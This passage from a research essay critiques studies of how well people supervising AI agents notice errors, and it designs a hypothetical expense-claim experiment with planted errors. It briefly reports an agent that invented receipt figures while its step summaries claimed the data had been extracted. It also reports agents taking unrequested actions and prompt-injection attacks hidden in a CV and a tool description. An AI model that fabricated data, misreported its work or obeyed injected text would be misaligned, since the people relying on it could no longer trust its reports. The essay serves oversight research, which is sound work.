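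Comparing the studies is not a reliable way to measure the effect of the instruction, because they were not arms of a randomised experiment. In the first study, nobody asked participants to judge correctness, and they noticed three of the six guessed prices. In the third, the researchers asked about every output, and participants caught 54% of the errors. The similarity of these figures does not establish that asking people to judge correctness makes almost no difference.

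That conclusion would be wrong because the studies differed in several ways. Participants in the first study were handling three live tasks and could change the plan, while those in the third reviewed one finished task. A guessed aquarium price may be easier or harder to spot than the errors in the later tasks. The researchers chose those tasks partly because no single screenshot could show whether the agent had done them correctly. "Noticing" meant a remark in one study and a formal verdict in the other. Eight of the 12 people in the second study had also already taken part in the first.

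The sample was also small. The 95% confidence interval for three out of six is 12% to 88%, so the instruction could have had no effect or a very large one in either direction. Randomly assigning people to two groups with the same tasks, agent and errors would have removed the other differences, but it would have required many more than 12 people.

### Asking afterwards about anything unusual

Li and colleagues tried to avoid drawing participants' attention to errors. Their tutorial encouraged participants to focus naturally on the task, and each participant had a role and a goal, such as choosing the best job applicant. Each participant did three of nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. For instance, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that applicant, and an altered tool description made it add $10 to one company's fare.

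Some cues to think about errors remained. Just before the tasks, a questionnaire asked participants how often they double-checked AI systems and how confident they were that they could spot problems. About three-quarters said they checked often. The researchers also gave everyone some kind of warning:

- a disclaimer shown once at the start
- a small reminder beside every response from the agent
- a dialog box that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious, and which participants had to acknowledge

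Participants reported something unusual in 8.6% of cases with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Every group received a warning, so these results don't measure the effect of a warning compared with none. The disclaimer group is probably similar to a group with no warning, since only 24% of its members noticed the disclaimer.

An interrupting alert, unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes, points to a particular output, so a participant who sees it has good reason to think that output is wrong. She may answer "Yes, I noticed something unusual" because of the alert, without having checked anything.

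#### What counted as noticing

Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted those who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" as having perceived the attack. Reading the question might have made some participants suspicious who had suspected nothing during the task, and "Unsure" is an easy answer for anyone who can't remember exactly what the agent wrote.

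Without clean tasks, the study cannot measure how often participants would say the same about normal output. If 5% would answer "Yes" or "Unsure" after a task with no attack, the 8.6% would mean that only about 4% had really perceived one. The stricter measure, the share of participants who correctly described what had gone wrong, avoids much of this problem. Li and colleagues report 2.7% with the disclaimer and apparently 17.2% with the interrupting alert.

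However, correct identification can be too strict a measure. The museum visitor can stop the payment without knowing why her agent booked Sunday. Some attacks also left few visible signs. Participants had to look up the price elsewhere to discover the inflated fare, whereas the attack on the cover letters left the German word "Universität" in an English text. Participants with the disclaimer reported something unusual in 6.3% of cover-letter tasks, compared with 40% for those who saw the alert. For the travel task, the figures were 7.9% and 15%. The alert evidently helped more when people could verify the problem by reading what was already in front of them.

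The timing of the questions could matter too. Li and colleagues place them after all the tasks, but their sample questionnaire covers a single task, and its eighth question reveals the manipulation. If participants filled in such a questionnaire after each task, they did the remaining tasks knowing that the researchers had tampered with the materials.

#### Numbers that don't match

Li and colleagues report randomly assigning 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but the numbers in brackets beside the three percentages in their results are 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303.

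The rest of the results fit the second set of group sizes. Groups of 183, 60 and 60 would produce the reported overall perception rate of 14.1%, while groups of about 100 would produce nearly 18%. The other percentages also make sense only if each participant is counted three times, once per task. On that reading, the headline figure of 8.6% refers to 47 of 549 tasks, not participants. Another table lists 85 participants who perceived an attack, or 28% of the sample, presumably because it counts anyone who reported something at least once.

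The unequal groups are a bigger problem than the confusion between people and tasks. If the researchers regrouped participants after assigning them, perhaps by the warning they had actually seen, the groups may have differed in other ways from the start, since a participant who overlooks a warning might also overlook other things.

Even if assignment was random, the evidence that the interrupting alert worked better than the constant reminder is weak. The difference was five percentage points, and with 180 tasks in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to 14. The interval would be wider if it accounted for several answers coming from the same person. The evidence for a gap between the disclaimer and the other two warnings is stronger.

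### Programmers who learned how they had done

Dissanayake and colleagues invited programmers to a laboratory and recorded them with smart glasses, a smartwatch and screen capture while they used a coding agent. Each participant did two rounds of three short Python tasks. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a visible failure for another and code with a silent defect for the third. The silent defects passed the automated checks that participants had to run before handing in their work.

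The researchers warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. After each task, they also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, which gave participants a reason to check later suggestions.

In 65 of the 71 usable tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. That rate is probably weak evidence of how people check agents' work in ordinary programming. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed earlier said they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". *Human Oversight of Coding Agents in Practice* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents in their daily work, including the shortcuts they take.

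Most failures came after participants had started checking. One task was to total the charges on gym members' accounts, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the example provided, or ask the agent to check its own code, without exposing the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Across the 71 tasks, participants examined a relevant risk in 40, produced evidence of the actual defect in 35, recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by other routes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

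#### The improvement in the second round

Between rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results for their first three programs. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. The improvement has a rough 95% confidence interval of 1 to 46 percentage points, and it remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

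Practice could account for a good part of it. By the second round, participants knew the interface and had some idea of where the agent made mistakes. Some of the defects were also similar. In one set of tasks, the agent kept the first reading for a machine when it should have kept the latest, and in the other, it kept the first request from a gym member when it should have kept the earliest. A programmer who had learned to test one kind of duplicate would have known what to try with the other.

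Participants also learned from the results within the hour that code they had trusted was wrong, which programmers at work may not learn for months. Since everyone received the results, there was no comparison group to measure how much people improved through practice alone.

Demand characteristics may also have played a part. One participant expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly in the second round. This is the puzzle-solving Orne described, but the conclusion was also sensible, because the researchers had planted traps.

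A wish to look diligent explains the pattern less well. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 92% of first-round tasks and 91% of second-round tasks, so this visible effort did not increase. They did choose better tests and interpret the results better, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Trying harder might help with both, but participants seem more likely to have learned where to look from practice and from information about the agent's mistakes. Without a group that received no results, nobody can say how much each contributed.

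#### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when the agent wrote one correct program in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success can undo this.

Those 11 tasks came from only six people. In this experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, so a few weak programmers among the six could produce a low figure. Different tasks also fell in different positions, and success ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, although they had few tasks. A 95% confidence interval for one success in 11 reaches 41%.

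The counts also differ slightly. In the overall comparison, participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round, or 14 defects, but the breakdown by position adds up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

It is also odd that the visible failure had no effect overall. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before it in the same round and 40% of those that came after. This comparison is harder to interpret because everyone in the second round had already met a visible failure in the first. Still, the idea that carefulness disappears after one success fits poorly with the spacecraft simulation described earlier, where students who saw the aid fail once kept checking its diagnoses more completely through 20 correct ones. Dissanayake and colleagues themselves call their result suggestive.

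### Approving or denying an agent's actions

Yan recruited people who didn't work in the software industry and told them the study was about collaborating with an AI assistant. The participants supervised an agent as it handled email, a trip to the airport and other errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, while seven went beyond them, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

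One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing for each whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask, or was forbidden to act. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, the groups approved it 40%, 46% and 67% of the time, respectively.

The screen described each action in plain language, so participants could see what they were agreeing to, and these approvals aren't missed errors in the way the wrong museum date was. In the group that decided on everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Only 35% let it read private messages. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants which actions they would want the agent to take, and their later outcomes matched those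 preferences about three-quarters of the time.

Among participants who judged every action, seven of the 18 actions they saw were unrequested (39%), while those with the AI reviewer saw the same seven among only ten (70%). Based on the luggage experiments, we would expect the second group to be more suspicious, but it approved slightly more of the unrequested actions, though the difference is small enough to be chance. As in the studies of finished outputs, participants may have had no feedback to learn from.

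The high approval rate among people who had set rules is harder to explain. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when the agent asked. Some of the people most opposed to an action had blocked it in advance and never saw the request, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't be the main reason, because 60% of all the unrequested actions in this group went ahead, with blocked actions included in the total. Perhaps people who have written rules assume anything the rules don't block is acceptable. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, without random assignment.

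Participants had little reason to think for long, because they received $10 whatever they decided and the accounts were fictional. Those who judged all 18 actions took an average of about eight seconds over each. Participants may have been as hasty as people are at home, or hastier, unlike a programmer wearing smart glasses in a laboratory.

### Manipulative websites

Tang and colleagues didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. Each person did eight online tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, doing eight others. They could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

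The study's purpose can't have stayed secret past the first of the 16 tasks, because after every task participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had noticed manipulative design and how deceptive the website seemed. Tang and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, which stops this awareness from favouring either condition, but most of the results come from people who had reason to look for tricks.

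Supervised tasks went better than solo ones for ten of the 16 dark patterns, the same for four and worse for two. (The text of the paper gives 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties.) The person watching may not deserve much of the credit. When Operator worked alone in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Only in those five did a good outcome clearly depend on the supervisor:

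| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

About a dozen people contributed to each percentage, so the individual figures are very uncertain. The measure also counts a skipped task as a success, and participants faced no penalty for skipping. They often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't recognised.

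Tang and colleagues asked participants directly what they had noticed and found that supervising made them slightly less observant. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several explained that they had looked only at the product the agent chose. Recording avoidance alone would have wrongly suggested that participants noticed more when supervising.

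Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, also tested people against deceptive websites, and 97.4% of their 39 participants consented to privacy policies with malicious content. The participants did the tasks themselves, as a human baseline for comparison with the agents. They had no agent to supervise, so the result doesn't prove that human oversight of agents fails. It concerns whether people read the small print, which they rarely do outside the lab either.

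In a larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites. The strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions, but didn't improve participants' success at intervening in visible problems as much.

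That distinction is easy to lose when researchers plant the errors, because every participant then faces the same number. With a live agent, a strategy can look good because fewer errors occur. Interviews in the same study suggested that people intervened when they could see that a risky moment called for their judgment. Telling participants to look for errors would alert them that such moments were coming, and could therefore hide the difference between interfaces that the researchers hoped to measure.

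## Designing a study that estimates ordinary checking

A company whose staff miss an agent's errors needs to know whether they can find the errors when they look, and whether they look at all. Instructed error-seeking tests whether they can. Researchers can tell participants that one of 12 expense claims is wrong, give them plenty of time and ask them to find it. About 45 people are enough to estimate a detection rate of 90% to within nine percentage points. If most participants fail, urging staff to be careful won't help much, and the company should change what the screen shows.

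Researchers can't estimate how often people ordinarily check an agent's work from a session in which they have told everyone to look for errors. Product usage logs can show how often ordinary users open a receipt, but they rarely show which claims were wrong. Researchers therefore need an experiment in which they know where the error is and participants have their own reasons for using the agent.

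### Twelve expense claims

In this hypothetical study, employees of a company use an agent to file expense claims for a recent work trip. Each employee uploads photographs of 12 receipts. A few days later, the agent presents 12 completed forms, one at a time, and the employee can open the receipt, edit the form or submit it. She paid the expenses herself, so she would lose money if a form listed too low an amount. She also remembers the trip, so she has context that people reviewing a stranger's task lack.

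The researchers correct any real mistakes in the forms beforehand and plant one error, in the eleventh claim. The taxi receipt shows $45.50, but the agent's form shows $27.50. By then, the employee has seen ten correct claims, so the study hasn't taught her to expect errors. One error in 12 is still a high rate for a good agent, but she can learn of it only after the researchers have recorded what they need.

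A planted error should resemble one that agents make. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't read photographed bills, made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Summaries of the agents' steps often restated the instruction, such as extracting data from five receipts, even when the agent had invented the entries. In the expense study, the trace for the taxi claim can record "Read amount from receipt", so that only the receipt reveals the error. Agents have improved since 2025, so researchers should first run a current agent on a few hundred receipts to see what it still gets wrong.

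The cover story is true but incomplete. The invitation says that the researchers want to learn how staff use an agent to file expenses, and that the software records what they do in it. It doesn't mention errors, trust or checking. Employees work at their own desks, among their other tasks, for a fixed payment that they can't lose. They don't fill in a questionnaire about AI beforehand, and the software has no "Report a problem" button unless the commercial product has one.

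The researchers decide in advance what counts as checking. The main measure could be whether the employee opens the taxi receipt before submitting the claim. They separately record whether she detects the error, which she can show by correcting the form, refusing to submit it or later describing what was wrong. If the product shows the receipt beside the form, there is no click to log, so the study should keep that layout and rely on detection. Hiding the receipt behind a link would change the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

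Questions come only after the last claim, one per screen, with no way back:

1. How did filing your expenses go?
2. What do you think this study was about, and when did you first think so?
3. Did anything in the claims seem wrong or unusual?
4. If so, which claim was it, and what did you do about it?
5. Before you started, how many of the 12 claims did you expect to be wrong?
6. Here is the taxi claim beside its receipt. Had you noticed the difference?

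The order matters because each question reveals more than the one before. An employee who reads question 3 first will probably answer question 2 by saying that the study was about errors, even if she suspected nothing while working. Question 4 also identifies people who saw the error and decided that $18 wasn't worth disputing with the accounts department.

### Varying the instruction

The researchers then randomly assign employees to one of three groups, which differ only in what they read before the first claim:

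- The ordinary-use group reads how to open, edit and submit a form.
- The error-notice group also reads that the agent sometimes enters a wrong amount.
- The payment group reads the same notice and an offer of $5 for each wrong amount they correct.

The notice gives information without telling anyone to check, so its effect can be separated from that of an instruction. The offer of payment may still lead participants to think errors are common. If answers to Question 5 show that the payment group expected more errors than the notice group, the money was probably not the only cause of any extra checking.

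The table shows how the researchers might report the results, using invented figures for 100 people per group. Each person has one wrong claim and 11 correct ones, so each group has 1,100 correct claims. Flagging means changing an amount or refusing to submit a claim.

| Measure | Ordinary use | Error notice | Notice and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the taxi receipt | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
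| Detected and flagged the error | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Opened the receipt but missed the error | 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Flagged correct claims | 4 of 1,100 (0.4%) | 11 of 1,100 (1%) | 44 of 1,100 (4%) |

The estimate of ordinary checking is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. The notice raises checking by 20 percentage points and detection by 16. Payment raises both further, but 44 of the 100 flags in the paid group are false alarms, compared with 4 of 24 in ordinary use.

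Among people who opened the receipt, 72% of those given a notice found the error, compared with 67% in the ordinary-use group. This difference doesn't show that the notice made people better at reading receipts, because the researchers randomised the instruction, not the decision to look. The 50 people who opened the receipt after a notice include some who wouldn't have done so without one, and these people may read receipts more or less carefully than the 30 who opened it in the ordinary-use group.

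In each group, another 30 people should receive 12 correct claims. Their answers to question 3 show how often people report something unusual when nothing is wrong, a baseline that the study of agents with hidden instructions lacked.

### How many people and how many errors

The number of people needed in each group to tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

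The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of the assumed size if it exists. For checking rates of 30% and 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or just over 90 people. Recruiting 100 allows for a few dropouts.

Smaller differences and lower rates need far more people:

| Rates to tell apart | People per group |
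|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 |
| 20% and 36% | 120 |
| 30% and 40% | 353 |
| 3% and 6% | 745 |

The second row matches the detection rates in the first two groups of the expense study. With 100 people per group, that comparison would have about 73% power, so the sample would be slightly too small. The last row shows that if hardly anyone checks a reliable agent, even an instruction that doubles checking will be difficult to detect.

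Planting more errors per person adds limited precision because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. If those responses have a correlation of ρ, m errors per person provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] errors spread over different people. With a correlation of 0.5, five errors per person are equivalent to only 1.67, so the study would need about 54 people per group instead of 91. Ten errors per person would reduce that only to about 50, and no number of errors could bring it below 45.

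Putting five errors in 12 claims would raise the error rate to 42%, and an employee who caught the first would expect more. The researchers could keep the rate at one in 12 by spreading the five errors over 60 claims, but few employees have 60 receipts, and catching the first error would still change how an employee treated the remaining claims.

A better use of extra effort is to vary the error between people. One employee gets a wrong taxi fare, another a hotel bill in the wrong currency and a third a lunch under the wrong date. Each person still sees only one error after a run of correct work, but the results no longer depend on how easy one particular error is to spot. Researchers who want several errors per person can use the first to measure ordinary checking and the later ones to study how people respond to failure.

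### Misleading people with their permission

Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* distinguishes giving participants false information from incomplete disclosure, which means withholding part of a study's purpose or procedures. The cover story in the expense study is incomplete disclosure. The false taxi fare is false information, because the researchers present a number they invented as the agent's work. The guidance also quotes American Psychological Association standards, which allow deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. The second condition is easy to meet here, since telling employees about the error would turn the study into instructed error-seeking.

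Participants can still agree in general terms to be misled. Oregon State University offers a sample consent-form sentence explaining that the form leaves out some information about the research question for scientific reasons and that participants will learn more afterwards. Brown University considers this kind of prior agreement sufficient for many studies.

In the United States, such an agreement can also affect how much review a study needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* exempts certain brief and harmless behavioural studies from its main requirements. If researchers deceive participants about a study's nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to be unaware of it or misled about it. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, justifies this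 on the grounds that the risk is low and the agreement respects people's autonomy.

A sentence in the consent form about withheld information may make participants suspicious. All three groups read it, so it shouldn't favour one of them, but it could increase checking in all three and make the 30% figure too high. An ethics board can approve a form that omits the sentence if the risk is minimal, participants' rights don't suffer, the study would otherwise be impracticable, and participants get the missing information afterwards where possible. Researchers can use the bounding method described earlier to estimate how much participants' wish to please affects the checking rate.

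The error must do no harm. In the expense study, the company pays $45.50 for the taxi whatever the employee submits, and the false amount never reaches its accounts. The greater risk is to the employee's reputation, because her manager might think less of her for approving a wrong claim. The researchers should keep names out of the data and give the company only group results.

In the debriefing, the employee learns that the researchers planted the error, why they couldn't say so earlier, and that she has lost no money. If she missed the error, the researchers can truthfully add that it is understandable to trust the eleventh form after ten correct ones. Under the psychologists' standards, this explanation should come as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection. But one debriefed employee could warn a whole department. Oregon State University accepts that an ethics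 board may allow a delay for this reason when the risk is low, so the researchers could email everyone once the last person has finished.

Participants must then be free to withdraw their data, and withdrawals can distort the results. If ten of the 70 people who didn't open the receipt withdraw out of embarrassment, the checking rate in the ordinary-use group rises from 30% to 33%. The researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

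### Planting errors in ordinary work

An employer can plant errors in the daily work of people who use AI. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose this as a routine safety practice, modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send their staff. A reliance drill deliberately worsens an AI system's output to see whether a user follows its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The organisation chooses the mistake, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for unintended harm and then helps people who relied on the system too much.

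Hunter and colleagues' main example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. The system inserts a small but important medical mistake into about one email in a thousand. The software blocks sending during the drill, so no patient receives the email, and a doctor who tries to send it gets a warning. Doctors could suspend drills when something is urgent. Hunter and colleagues rule out drills in live nuclear command and control, where misleading anyone is too dangerous. They also warn that staff may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

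The proposal includes a plan for a trial on at least 150 medical students, but no results. The best evidence from a long-running practice of the same kind comes from airports. In threat image projection, X-ray machines insert pictures of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags and record whether the security officer notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such insertions shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The target insertion rate was 2.9% of bags.

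The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. An officer whose score on the projected items was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise an average 79% chance to roughly 85%. But officers found projected items more often than real ones, so the scores were better for comparing officers than for estimating how many real items they would catch.

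Some projected items look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 600 of these images to 83 officers. Items at an odd angle to everything else in the tray were easier to spot. This affected about one image in six, and the researchers estimate that without it the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted errors in an agent's work could also look artificial, for instance if the false fare read "$27.5" on a form where every other amount had two decimal places.

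Scoring individuals takes many drills. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected items per officer were enough to separate stronger from weaker officers with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, as long as the items weren't too easy. Decisions with consequences for an officer, such as compulsory retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. If a doctor also needed 100 drills, and one in every thousand emails was a drill, a doctor who sends 40 AI-drafted emails a day would need about ten years. Two hundred such doctors would together complete 100 drills in 13 working days, so rare drills can measure a hospital's checking rate quickly, but not an individual doctor's.

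#### When people know about the drills

The officers in the airport study knew that the machines were testing them. Airports project items partly to make threats less rare and so keep officers looking. This added vigilance is a source of error for a researcher who wants to know how people behave without drills.

Suppose the expense agent gets one claim in 500 wrong, and the company announces that it will plant an error in one claim in 50. The chance that the next claim contains an error rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. If $18 is at stake, opening the receipt has a 90% chance of exposing the error, and catching a planted error is worth as much to the employee as catching a real one, the expected gain from looking rises from about 3 cents to 36 cents. If looking takes 10 cents' worth of effort, it is worthwhile only with the drills, so the checking rate the company measures would hold only while the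 drills continue. Under the threshold formula, known drills can also increase false alarms.

People can also learn to recognise drills. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), an audit of the US agency that screens air passengers, compared covert tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by visiting teams. At passenger checkpoints, officers did better in the local tests in all three half-year periods that GAO examined. At one airport, the local official in charge stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer said colleagues often recognised a test because the same bag came through every time. A separate team of inspectors tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round because they had no reliable way to stop news of the tests from spreading.

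Recognising drills can even make people less careful about real problems. When an airport officer reports a suspicious item, the machine immediately shows whether the item was projected. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see only projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it inserted nothing. An employee who queries a taxi fare and learns that it wasn't a drill could likewise assume the fare is legitimate.

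An employer who wants to estimate ordinary checking should analyse each person's first drill separately, because it takes place before feedback has changed what they expect. Later drills show how well the programme works as training. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial that could help distinguish ordinary checking from the effect of training, with an optional group of students who receive the false advice but no feedback on it.

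### What studies report now

Research on AI advice rarely separates whether people checked the advice from whether they found the error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 8 reported under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Others counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. In the expense study, all 80 people in the ordinary-use group who submitted the wrong fare would count as over-reliant, although 70 never looked at the receipt and 10 looked but missed the error.

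In 20 of the 22 studies, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. This lets researchers calculate, for example, how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. But it can't measure how people ordinarily check an agent's work, because people don't normally do the task themselves first. An employee who had to enter every amount before seeing the agent's form would already have read the taxi receipt.

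Twenty studies also used participants without expertise in the task, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis criticise the reliance on one-off tasks that matter little to participants. Sample size is less of an obstacle, since the studies recruited 309 people on average, about enough for the three main groups of the expense study.

Readers can judge how far a checking rate applies to ordinary use only if they know what participants experienced. A paper on agent oversight should therefore disclose:

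- the exact wording of the invitation, consent form, instructions, warnings and questions, in the order participants read them
- the error rate, including any practice round, with the position of each error and any feedback participants received
- what participants earned, what they could gain or lose by finding or missing an error, and whether they could forfeit their fee
- who watched them, what the software recorded and whether they expected an interview
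- what participants guessed about the purpose, when the researchers asked, and how many suspected a planted error before they reached one
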